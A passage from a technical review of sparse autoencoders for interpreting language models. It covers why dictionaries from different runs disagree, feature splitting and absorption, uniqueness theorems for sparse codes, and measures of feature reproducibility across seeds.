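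Paulo and Belrose argue that the seed matters so much because the training loss has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment can improve), and the starting point determines which one a run reaches. TopK may make this worse because an entry's coefficient jumps to zero as soon as the entry drops out of the largest k. The disagreement between runs need not be random. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) find in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the unstable entries of different runs lie in much the same regions of activation space.

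Starting SAEs from the same seed can also make their features more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Earlier work had matched the dictionaries of neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

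Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain all of a model's features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features do not break down into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, all for one layer of GPT-2.

To test completeness, the researchers inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. An inserted entry should improve the reconstruction if it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If the smaller dictionary already represents that information, the reconstruction should get worse because it now includes the information twice. Inserted entries tended to reduce the error when their cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was 0.7 or less, and to increase it when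 they had a closer match. By adding the entries without a close match and using the others to replace the entries they overlapped with, the researchers could turn a small dictionary step by step into a larger one.

Of the 1,536 entries in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close neighbour in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest entries in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to it. When the phrase appeared, squared error rose by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary therefore missed something about these texts, rather than only describing them more coarsely.

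Judged by reconstruction error alone, the largest dictionary is the best choice. The error fell from 1.89 to 1.14 as dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 98,304 entries, while the number of active entries stayed between 42 and 44. But the entries of large dictionaries often combine several things, like the combined entries for colour and shape. To test for this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of their dictionary with 49,152 entries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

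To test whether these breakdowns were meaningful, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked it to choose the original entry from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73 percent of a sample of 1,000 entries, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of ordinary dictionaries about the same size as the meta-SAE. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the breakdowns leave out a good deal. They also show only that a direction can be rebuilt from simpler ones. GPT-2's later layers might still process Einstein as a single item, for example by retrieving facts that are true of him but of no other German physicist.

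Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several sizes and choose whichever suits the task. They do not rule out that canonical features exist, and they studied only two small models.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a single entry in a small dictionary is split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One entry responds to tokens that start with a capital L and another to those that start with a lowercase l, with no single entry for both. This does little harm to interpretation, since both entries are easy to find and together they cover the letter. Whether one entry or two is better depends on what one wants to know.

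Absorption is harder to notice. Another dictionary for the same model has an entry that appears to stand for "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". The dictionary has a separate entry for "short" in its various spellings, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction, so it represents the first letter of this word in place of the general entry. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by ablating entries on prompts that asked the model for a word's first letter. Ablating the "short" entry had by far the largest effect on the answer, but it no longer had a significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" part from the entry's direction.

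Sparsity causes this absorption, for the same reason that it can favour combined entries for colour and shape. If the direction of the "short" entry includes the "starts with S" direction, that one entry can rebuild the activation for "short", where separate entries would need two. The general "starts with S" entry then must not activate on "short", or the reconstruction would include its direction twice. Chanin and colleagues checked this on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four exactly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only in the presence of another, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

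Language has many such pairs, like "dog" and "animal", where everything that fits the first also fits the second. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases in which the general entry does not activate at all and one other entry clearly dominates.

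Later experiments count against absorption as the main cause of the disagreement between seeds. The EleutherAI post had suggested this explanation, since different runs could absorb different words at about the same loss. But the runs agreed more after longer training, which tends to increase absorption, and less when more active entries were allowed, which tends to reduce it. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, although they note that the available test may not work well on the kind of layer they used.

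### Readable features from random networks

If several dictionaries reconstruct equally well at the same sparsity, we might choose the one whose entries are easiest to describe. A good test of this idea is to apply SAEs to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and automatically scored how interpretable the entries were.

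In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance in a control that kept the trained network but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the test was not simply too easy.

The control suggests a likely explanation. A random network still receives the same vector every time a given word appears, and its layers do not erase that regularity. An SAE can therefore find an entry that is active on one particular word, which makes the entry easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random networks. The SAEs therefore found something different in the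 trained networks, but this difference had little or no effect on the readability score.

The random networks did score noticeably lower on the smallest models, and Bricken's group had earlier found a clear difference for a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues do not claim that the features of trained networks are meaningless. Their experiment shows that a good description establishes only that an entry follows some pattern in the text, not whether the network learned that pattern or uses it. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that one dictionary is closer to the model's features than another.

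In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they started each dictionary direction at random and kept its cosine similarity with that starting direction at 0.8 or above, so the seed largely determined the dictionary. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for SAEs without the restriction. With a closely related SAE design, the readability scores were 0.88 with the restriction and 0.90 without it. Freezing the directions completely reduced the variance explained to 58 percent, so training them does improve the fit. But most of the improvement is available close to their starting points, which may partly explain why different seeds lead to different dictionaries with similar scores.

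Their other experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some common and some rare. Four kinds of SAE with the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all common ones, while TopK recovered 43 percent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the others almost none. So variance explained is a poor guide to how many true features a dictionary contains, even when we know that they exist. TopK did best here, although it was the less reproducible method on GPT-2. However, the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike features of real text.

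### Training time and the amount of data

Some of the disagreement between runs comes from stopping training too early. Liu (*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, ICML 2026) trained SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data. The similarity between dictionaries from different runs, measured as the average cosine with the nearest neighbour, was still no better than chance after tens of passes. It continued to rise for more than a thousand passes and levelled off at 0.73.

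Even two dictionaries of random directions would show some similarity, because in a large set each direction has a fairly close neighbour by luck. Liu calculated this chance level as about 0.30 for the arithmetic network, so the final similarity was 2.44 times chance, and an average of 0.30 would have meant no more agreement than chance. A related ICML paper, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reports the same pattern when computing power is limited, in that reconstruction appears to have settled while the similarity between decoders is still within 1.5 percent of chance.

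Liu found the same delay in Pythia models. In one layer of the 410-million-parameter version, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level of agreement after enough training. Larger dictionaries probably take longer to settle, so unfinished training may explain part of the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found in large dictionaries. I doubt this is the main reason, because they had already trained those dictionaries on 8 billion tokens.

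In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each dictionary with one from a full run on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to that of the full run at 5 million activations and very close at 25 million. Readability did not improve steadily with more data, and some of the smaller runs scored higher than the full one. The features converged much more slowly than reconstruction did. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B with two kinds of SAE, L1 and BatchTopK. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active entries over a batch of activations instead of the number for each activation.

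| SAE type | Activations used | Encoder and decoder pairings agree | Shared at 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| L1 | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| L1 | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The third column counts entries matched to the same partner by both encoder and decoder, however distant that partner is. The gap between the last two columns shows how much the results depend on the threshold. In one pair with a low cosine, the entry from the small run responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner in the full run responded to mathematical formatting and code. Pairs with high cosines had nearly identical descriptions.

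These sharing rates may be optimistic. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs also started from the same seed. Different seeds would probably give lower rates.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, a run on a fixed fraction of it and a run on all of it will approach the same dictionary. The proof assumes that the training objective has only one best dictionary, apart from reordering, and that training finds it. Given how much dictionaries differ between seeds after 8 billion tokens, at least one of these assumptions probably fails in practice.

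The usual scores can favour different dictionaries. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were far apart from one another, instead of a random sample of the same size, the entries were easier to describe in 79 percent of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. Ranking dictionaries by readability would therefore often lead to a different choice than ranking them by reconstruction. Using both scores at the same sparsity still doesn't identify a single best dictionary, because many dissimilar dictionaries do about equally well on both.

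## The view that sparsity identifies the true features

Long before sparse autoencoders, mathematicians proved that a sparse enough description is unique under certain conditions. If activations meet those conditions, the true features are a fact about the network, and a large, well-trained dictionary with the right sparsity should contain them. Different runs produce different dictionaries, but this doesn't show that a network has no true features, because the runs may have failed to find them.

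### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose we know the dictionary D, and we know that at most m of its entries are active. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, state the classical condition under which each activation has only one such code, which is that the spark of D is greater than 2m. The spark is the smallest number of entries that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with every weight nonzero, equals zero. If an activation had two different codes with at most m active entries each, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2m entries that equals zero, which a spark above 2m rules out.

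For example, suppose each activation has four numbers and the dictionary has five entries. Entries d₁ to d₄ each have a single 1, in the first, second, third and fourth place respectively, and zeros elsewhere, while d₅ is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Any four of these entries are linearly independent, so the spark is 5, and codes with two active entries are unique. The activation (1, 1, 0, 0), for instance, is d₁ + d₂. No other pair produces it, because the pair would have to include d₅, which adds the same amount to the third and fourth numbers, and the other entry can cancel only one of them. If we allow three active entries, the code is no longer unique, because 2d₅ − d₃ − d₄ gives the same activation.

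If d₅ is instead (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), it lies halfway between d₁ and d₂. When d₁ stands for French and d₂ for legal text, d₅ stands for French legal text. The entries d₁, d₂ and d₅ are linearly dependent, so the spark falls to 3, and (1, 1, 0, 0) has two codes, d₁ + d₂ and 1.41d₅. The condition therefore excludes dictionaries that contain two features and their combination.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable, so researchers use substitutes. One is the largest cosine μ between any two entries, ignoring its sign, since the spark is always at least 1 + 1/μ. In the first example μ is 0.5, which guarantees a spark of only 3 when the real value is 5. Another is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

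(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of active entries. In other words, D roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. If this holds for up to 2m active entries with δ below 1, no such code can produce zero, so the spark is greater than 2m. The property also limits the harm from imperfect reconstruction, because two codes that give nearly the same activation must themselves be nearly the same.

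Similar conditions also make the dictionary unique when the activations are varied enough, but training may still not find it. Wang's group generated data from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. Random directions almost always satisfy the spark condition, yet the entries of an ordinary SAE had an average cosine of only 0.48 with the true directions they were matched to. An SAE trained to rank its entries, with the first few having to reconstruct the data without the rest, reached 0.81.

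### The theory of atomic features

Classical results mostly assume a dictionary of the correct size, which nobody knows for a language model. In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published a theory that does not need this assumption. (Kleinberg also proved the impossibility theorem for clustering.) They start from a single postulate: there is a dictionary A with M entries, and a non-negative code z(x) with at most K active entries, such that

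f(x) = Az(x)

for every text x, where f(x) is the model's vector for that text. They also require that no combination of up to 2K entries nearly cancels, which is the lower half of restricted isometry. They call the entries of A atoms.

Peng and his co-authors' first theorem assumes richness, meaning that every set of K atoms occurs together in some texts and in sufficiently varied strengths. It compares A with other dictionaries that rebuild every vector exactly and satisfy the same isometry condition. All of them need at least K active entries, and any dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K of them on some text. The paper compares this to someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and might invent the word "sidewalktree" to save a word. To describe a tree on its own, they would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", using two words instead of one.

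The theorem does not apply to the earlier example of ten colours and ten shapes, in which 100 combined entries rebuilt every activation exactly with one active entry instead of two, because every colour and shape had the same fixed strength. If strengths vary, an activation can be strongly green and faintly triangular, and a single "green triangle" entry, with its fixed proportions, cannot rebuild it. Richness is a demanding assumption, however. No word starts with both A and B, so a set of atoms that includes both first letters would never occur together.

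The second theorem, the recovery principle, does not need every combination to occur. It covers a dictionary with m entries, fewer than M, trained on a particular collection of texts. It assumes that the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size, that no atom almost always accompanies another, and that the researcher has set the number of active entries to K or close to it. The dictionary then contains a close match for every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with the square root of m, so quadrupling the dictionary's size only doubles that number. This is a weak guarantee, although SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms in the group's simulations.

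Peng and colleagues checked the theorems in the proof-checking language Lean and derived three predictions from them. They tested the predictions on two models that turn text into vectors, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The tests used about 90 million texts and TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries.

The first prediction is that many entries of a small dictionary will also appear in every larger one. About 70 percent of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionary had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. The table gives this share for three sizes. For Gemini, it also gives the share of entries with a match in a dictionary of the same size trained from another seed.

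| Dictionary size | In every larger dictionary, Gemini | In every larger dictionary, Nemotron | In another seed, Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

Entries that were active more often tended to persist, as the theory predicts. The share that persisted was lowest for the dictionary with 32,768 entries, even though it was compared with only two larger dictionaries. The results therefore support a core of common, stable features better than they support the claim that every entry in a large dictionary is an atom.

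The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. Across pairs of training sets, 26 to 59 percent of entries matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15 percent matched, and typically about 1 percent. Some of the training sets overlapped, which probably explains part of the agreement, but other pairs came from separate datasets, such as the Wikipedia-based datasets and the rest.

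The third prediction is that if feature splitting makes a general feature disappear as the dictionary grows, the feature will return when the dictionary grows further. In the 512-entry Gemini dictionary, one entry was active on at least 88 percent of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 entries, the best entry for the letter A still covered the "ah" words, but only 24 to 39 percent of each of the other groups. With 131,072 entries, one entry again covered at least 93 percent of each group, and there were also separate entries for the two-letter beginnings. Averaged over hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, the two largest dictionaries detected both broad and narrow categories best. But the dip at intermediate sizes vanished when the smaller dictionaries had the same 128 active entries as the largest one. Splitting may therefore result more from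 too few active entries than from too small a dictionary.

### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Even if every run finds the same dictionary, different runs may activate different entries for the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* with a dictionary that has four entries in one plane. If the entries are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), we can rebuild the activation (1, 1) by adding the first two, or by adding the last two and multiplying the sum by 0.75. Both codes have two active entries and no error, so TopK does not favor either, and one run could use the first pair while another uses the second.

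Restricted isometry would prevent this, but checking it means examining every possible combination of entries. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that arise in the data, a condition they call approximate restricted isometry. They take two random activations, collect all the entries active on either, and require the dictionary to preserve the length of any code that uses only those entries. This condition cannot establish that a dictionary is correct for all possible activations, but researchers can measure it and train for it.

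They prove that two SAEs that meet this condition and have low reconstruction error must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from order and sign. The differences approach zero as the error does. The theorem also assumes that the data use the entries in enough different combinations and strengths, and in particular that no two entries are always active together. While formalizing the proof in Lean, they found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and replaced it.

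The identifiable SAE makes up to three changes to TopK. It allows negative coefficients, so one entry can represent both a direction and its opposite. It adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards approximate isometry. In one version, it also replaces the one-pass encoder with five steps of refinement. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another, first on artificial data with 4,096 known directions and then on activations from Pythia-160M. Overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

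| Type of SAE | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia | Average decoder cosine, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.166 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.177 |
| With isometry penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.148 |

Each SAE had 40 active entries per activation, so two runs with an overlap of 0.40 shared about 23 of them, and two with an overlap of 0.63 shared about 31. On artificial data, the full method made the runs agree almost perfectly. On Pythia, negative coefficients helped most, while the five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction and the worst agreement. Nelson's group suspects that training gets stuck before it reaches the best solution. Another possible explanation is that the artificial data was generated from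 a sparse dictionary, while Pythia's activations may not have been, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### When the sparsity setting is wrong

Peng's recovery principle requires roughly the right number of active entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested the effect of this number on artificial data made from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. SAEs with 11 active entries recovered the features exactly. With 18, many entries were correct but some mixed features together, and with 5, every entry was a mixture.

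Mixing features reduces the error when the SAE cannot use enough entries. Suppose "rain" and "umbrella" have directions at right angles, each with strength 1, and only one entry may be active. On a text about both, the "rain" entry leaves a squared error of 1. If we tilt it 10 degrees towards "umbrella", the error on that text falls to 0.66, while the error on texts about rain alone rises from 0 to 0.03. The tilt lowers the average error if umbrellas appear in more than about 8 percent of the texts about rain. When features tend to exclude each other, an entry for one tilts away from the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that an entry for French poetry could acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

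In their experiment with 5 active entries, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary that contained exactly the true features. Anyone who compared the two at equal sparsity would have rejected the correct dictionary. The researchers also prove that when the number of active entries is set too low, the true dictionary is not even a local optimum, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Raising the number later in training did not fully fix the problem, but starting too high and then lowering it did.

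Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the right sparsity without knowing the features by measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary entries. Entries that mix features share components, so their cosines are higher. On the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true sparsity. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with dictionaries of 32,768 entries, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 entries were active. SAEs near that point also did best on tests that use a few entries to identify a known concept. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active entries.

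Defenders of true features can reasonably use this to explain some of the failures in the literature. But in the main experiments the known features were all at right angles, which suits a measure based on low cosines. On one layer of Gemma the measure was almost flat over a wide range, so it is better at ruling out settings that are far too low than at finding the best one. There may be no single best setting, since with 750 active entries some entries seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that runs with different seeds agreed less when more entries could be active, so having too few active entries probably does not explain most of the disagreement between runs.

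### Choosing by description length

Counting bits, as in the example of colours and shapes, is one way to choose both the size and the sparsity of a dictionary. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) applies the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest complete description, counting the bits for both the data and the model's own parameters. The framework was meant for cases where sparsity is a modelling device, not a hypothesis about the data.

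Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the idea to SAEs. To send someone an activation, we have to say which entries are active and how strongly. With L0 active entries out of D, and B bits for each coefficient, this takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

An SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7 bits per coefficient takes about 1,405 bits per token, while sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376. This comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because its reconstruction explains only 93 percent of the variance. Using fewer active entries saves bits on coefficients, but keeping the same accuracy then usually requires a larger dictionary, so identifying each active entry takes more bits.

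An experiment on images of handwritten digits compared the description lengths of SAEs with equal error. The sparsest SAE had dictionary entries that looked like whole digits from the training set, and the densest had small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, because most people would also choose strokes as the features.

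Description length can also decide whether two features should have a third entry for their combination. Suppose that A and B are each present in 10 percent of activations. A combined entry always makes the code sparser, but the cost in bits depends on how often A and B occur together:

| | A and B separate | With a combined entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together in 1% of activations: active entries | 0.20 | 0.19 |
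| Together in 1% of activations: bits | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Together in 5% of activations: active entries | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Together in 5% of activations: bits | 0.94 | 0.86 |

If A and B are independent, they occur together 1 percent of the time, and keeping them separate gives a shorter encoding. If they occur together 5 percent of the time, adding a combined entry makes the encoding shorter. This comparison counts only the length needed to record which entries are active, with each entry encoded separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard this as a principled limit on splitting. But whether to add the combined entry depends on the texts as well as the network. If A is French and B is legal, the shortest encoding for the same network could use two entries on general web text and three on the archives of a Paris law firm.

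Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out another difficulty. The method cannot choose the sparsity for a dictionary of fixed size, because it compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction, and at a fixed size fewer active entries usually mean a larger error. We can get around this by also counting the bits needed to correct the error. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets its training objective in this way, as a sum of terms for the error, the coefficients and each dictionary entry in use. The best dictionary then depends on how precisely we want to reconstruct the activations, which the data do not determine.

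### Features that occur together

If two atoms are always present together, no dictionary method can separate them. Peng and colleagues accept this, and their theorems and Nelson's both assume that it doesn't happen. Suppose a network has one direction for rain and another for clouds, but every text that mentions one also mentions the other, and the two directions are always equally strong. The activations then contain only their sum. An experimenter might still find that later layers respond to each direction differently.

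Much more commonly, one feature implies another, as "labrador" implies "dog". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty must satisfy. Roughly, two entries with similar directions can coexist only if each varies enough while the other is off. But "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off. Dorrell proves that such a pair is never optimal, whatever the angle between their directions, unless the directions are identical. Splitting and absorption both avoid this by making the entries mutually exclusive, so we should expect them whether or not the network represents dogs in general.

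Dorrell tested the conditions on an existing SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of entries on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared when he applied the SAE to other layers, to French and German Wikipedia, or to computer code. For example, an entry for French loan words is rarely active on English text, but it was active on so much of the French text that it was active everywhere a more specific grammatical entry was. The absence of violations on the training text therefore reflects the training objective and the choice of text, and is weak evidence about how GPT-2 organizes concepts.

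The two theories also make opposite predictions for very large dictionaries. Peng expects general and specific features to appear side by side. Dorrell shows that an L1 penalty keeps favouring finer splits until each direction in which the data lie has its own entry, for the same reason that it favours combined entries for colour and shape. Both can be right because they make different assumptions. Peng's theorems limit the number of active entries instead of their total size, and consider only dictionaries in which small sets of entries do not cancel, which excludes a dictionary with separate entries for French, legal and French legal text. Ordinary TopK training limits the number of active entries but does not rule out such cancellation, so the theorems do not guarantee that enlarging these dictionaries will keep revealing atoms.

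Even under Peng's assumptions, when one feature implies another, sparsity determines only which entries are active on which texts. Training can subtract some of the "dog" direction from the "labrador" direction and raise the "dog" coefficient on labradors to compensate. The reconstruction stays the same, and both entries are active on the same texts as before. This makes no difference to someone who only reads the entries, but steering with the "labrador" direction would now also reduce "dog".

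### Curves and planes

Some concepts do not look like single directions. The days of the year, for example, could lie on a circle, with 31 December next to 1 January. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) shows that an SAE can reconstruct a curve like this well by covering it with entries that each respond to a short stretch. In practice the coverage is uneven. Some stretches have more entries than necessary, each very specific, while on others several entries respond to the same values. Each entry may be easy to describe, but no single entry shows that the days form a circle.

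Peng's group replies that curves are compatible with atoms. If a few atoms tend to be active together in certain proportions, their sums trace a curve, and small sets of entries did reproduce such shapes for dates and colours. This shows only that atoms could produce the curves. A smooth circle also has no natural place for a tile to begin, so different runs could place their tiles differently and reconstruct the circle equally well. The runs would then disagree even though training had not failed.

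The basic unit could also be a small block of dimensions instead of one direction, with only a few blocks active at a time. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compared the two on activations from DINOv3, an image model. Describing the activations to the same accuracy took fewer bits with blocks than with single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions were best. So description length, which some researchers use to choose among dictionaries of single directions, may favor blocks over any such dictionary. We do not know whether the same holds for language models.

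### From text embeddings to language models

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on embeddings, where one vector represents a whole text, usually so that a search system can find related texts. A language model's residual stream may contain much information that search doesn't need, such as grammar and formatting. The theorems apply to any vectors that satisfy the postulate, but success on embeddings is only weak evidence that residual streams satisfy it. The researchers name residual streams as the next thing to test.

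Results on language models are mixed. Leask and colleagues found many close matches between smaller and larger dictionaries for GPT-2, which fits the first prediction. But Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, whereas the theory predicts that general features will eventually return. Those dictionaries may have been too small or had too few active entries, so the result doesn't clearly refute the theory.

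A fair test would train dictionaries of increasing size on a residual stream, raise the number of active entries along with the size, and check whether the entry for "starts with S" becomes active on "short" again. If it did, and dictionaries trained from different seeds gave the same result, the case for atoms in language models would be much stronger, although the model's later layers might still not use the sparsest description of its activations.

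## The view that reproducible features are the ones to keep

Sparsity identifies the true features only under assumptions that nobody has verified for a language model. Comparing dictionaries from independent training runs requires far fewer assumptions. A feature that reflects something in the network should reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a different random seed, while one that arose by chance from the initialization probably won't. On this view, researchers should train several dictionaries and trust the features that reappear.

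### The argument for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, partly for practical reasons, that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction. Interpreting thousands of entries takes a lot of work, which is wasted if the next run produces different ones. Other researchers cannot replicate a finding about an entry that their own dictionaries lack. If a company publishes a dictionary trained on private data, outsiders cannot check its entries against the data, but they have more reason to trust entries that several runs found. People also assume consistency in many applications. For example, someone who ablates an entry to remove a bias from a model assumes that the entry is not an accident of one run.

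Their score pairs the entries of two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm and averages the cosines of the pairs, ignoring signs. In the earlier example with three entries per dictionary, the paired cosines were 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40, so the score is 0.70. Unlike the sharing rate, the score needs no threshold.

To test whether agreement between runs indicates correct features, Song's group generated 50,000 artificial activations from 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They used the same score to compare each dictionary with the true features. TopK SAEs reached 0.97 and L1 SAEs 0.63. Agreement between runs and agreement with the true features rose together during training and ended at similar levels.

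These dictionaries had exactly as many entries as there were true features. With 160 entries for 80 features, the match with the truth was still 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because different runs used their spare entries differently. With 80 entries for 800 features, the match with the truth was 0.75 and agreement between runs was 0.60. Agreement was lower in both cases, so Song and colleagues treat it as a practical lower bound on how well a dictionary matches the truth.

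On Pythia-160M, TopK dictionaries with 16,384 entries scored about 0.80. This figure is favourable because the researchers chose the settings that gave each SAE type its highest consistency. Common features matched more closely across runs than rare ones, with an average cosine of 0.96 in the most active group and 0.51 in the least active. A language model rated the similarity of paired entries' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7, so a high cosine usually means that two runs found the same feature.

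TopK did better than L1 in this comparison, whereas Paulo and Belrose found L1 more reproducible. One likely reason is that the L1 dictionaries had more rarely active entries, which lower an average over the whole dictionary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* excludes entries whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less, most of which collapsed during training. A ranking of SAE types by consistency can therefore depend on which entries are included.

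### How often a feature reappears

A score for a whole dictionary does not tell us which entries to keep. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this for each entry by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Every run had 16,384 entries, 64 of them active at a time, and saw the same billion tokens in the same order. The researchers took one run as the reference and checked each of its entries against the other 95 runs. The estimated reappearance probability of entry i is

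p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

where N is 95 and Xᵢ is the number of those runs that contain an entry with a cosine of at least 0.7 to entry i. An entry with a match in 57 runs has a probability of 0.6. The researchers call an entry stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

The average probability was about 0.75. Many entries reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The proportions depended on the type of SAE. The table includes JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each entry.

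| SAE type | Active entries | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The L1 dictionary was by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. Longer training made TopK more stable, but about 8 percent of its entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The unstable share also varied between models. It was 0.5 percent in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 47 percent in a dictionary of 65,536 entries for a layer of Pythia-160M.

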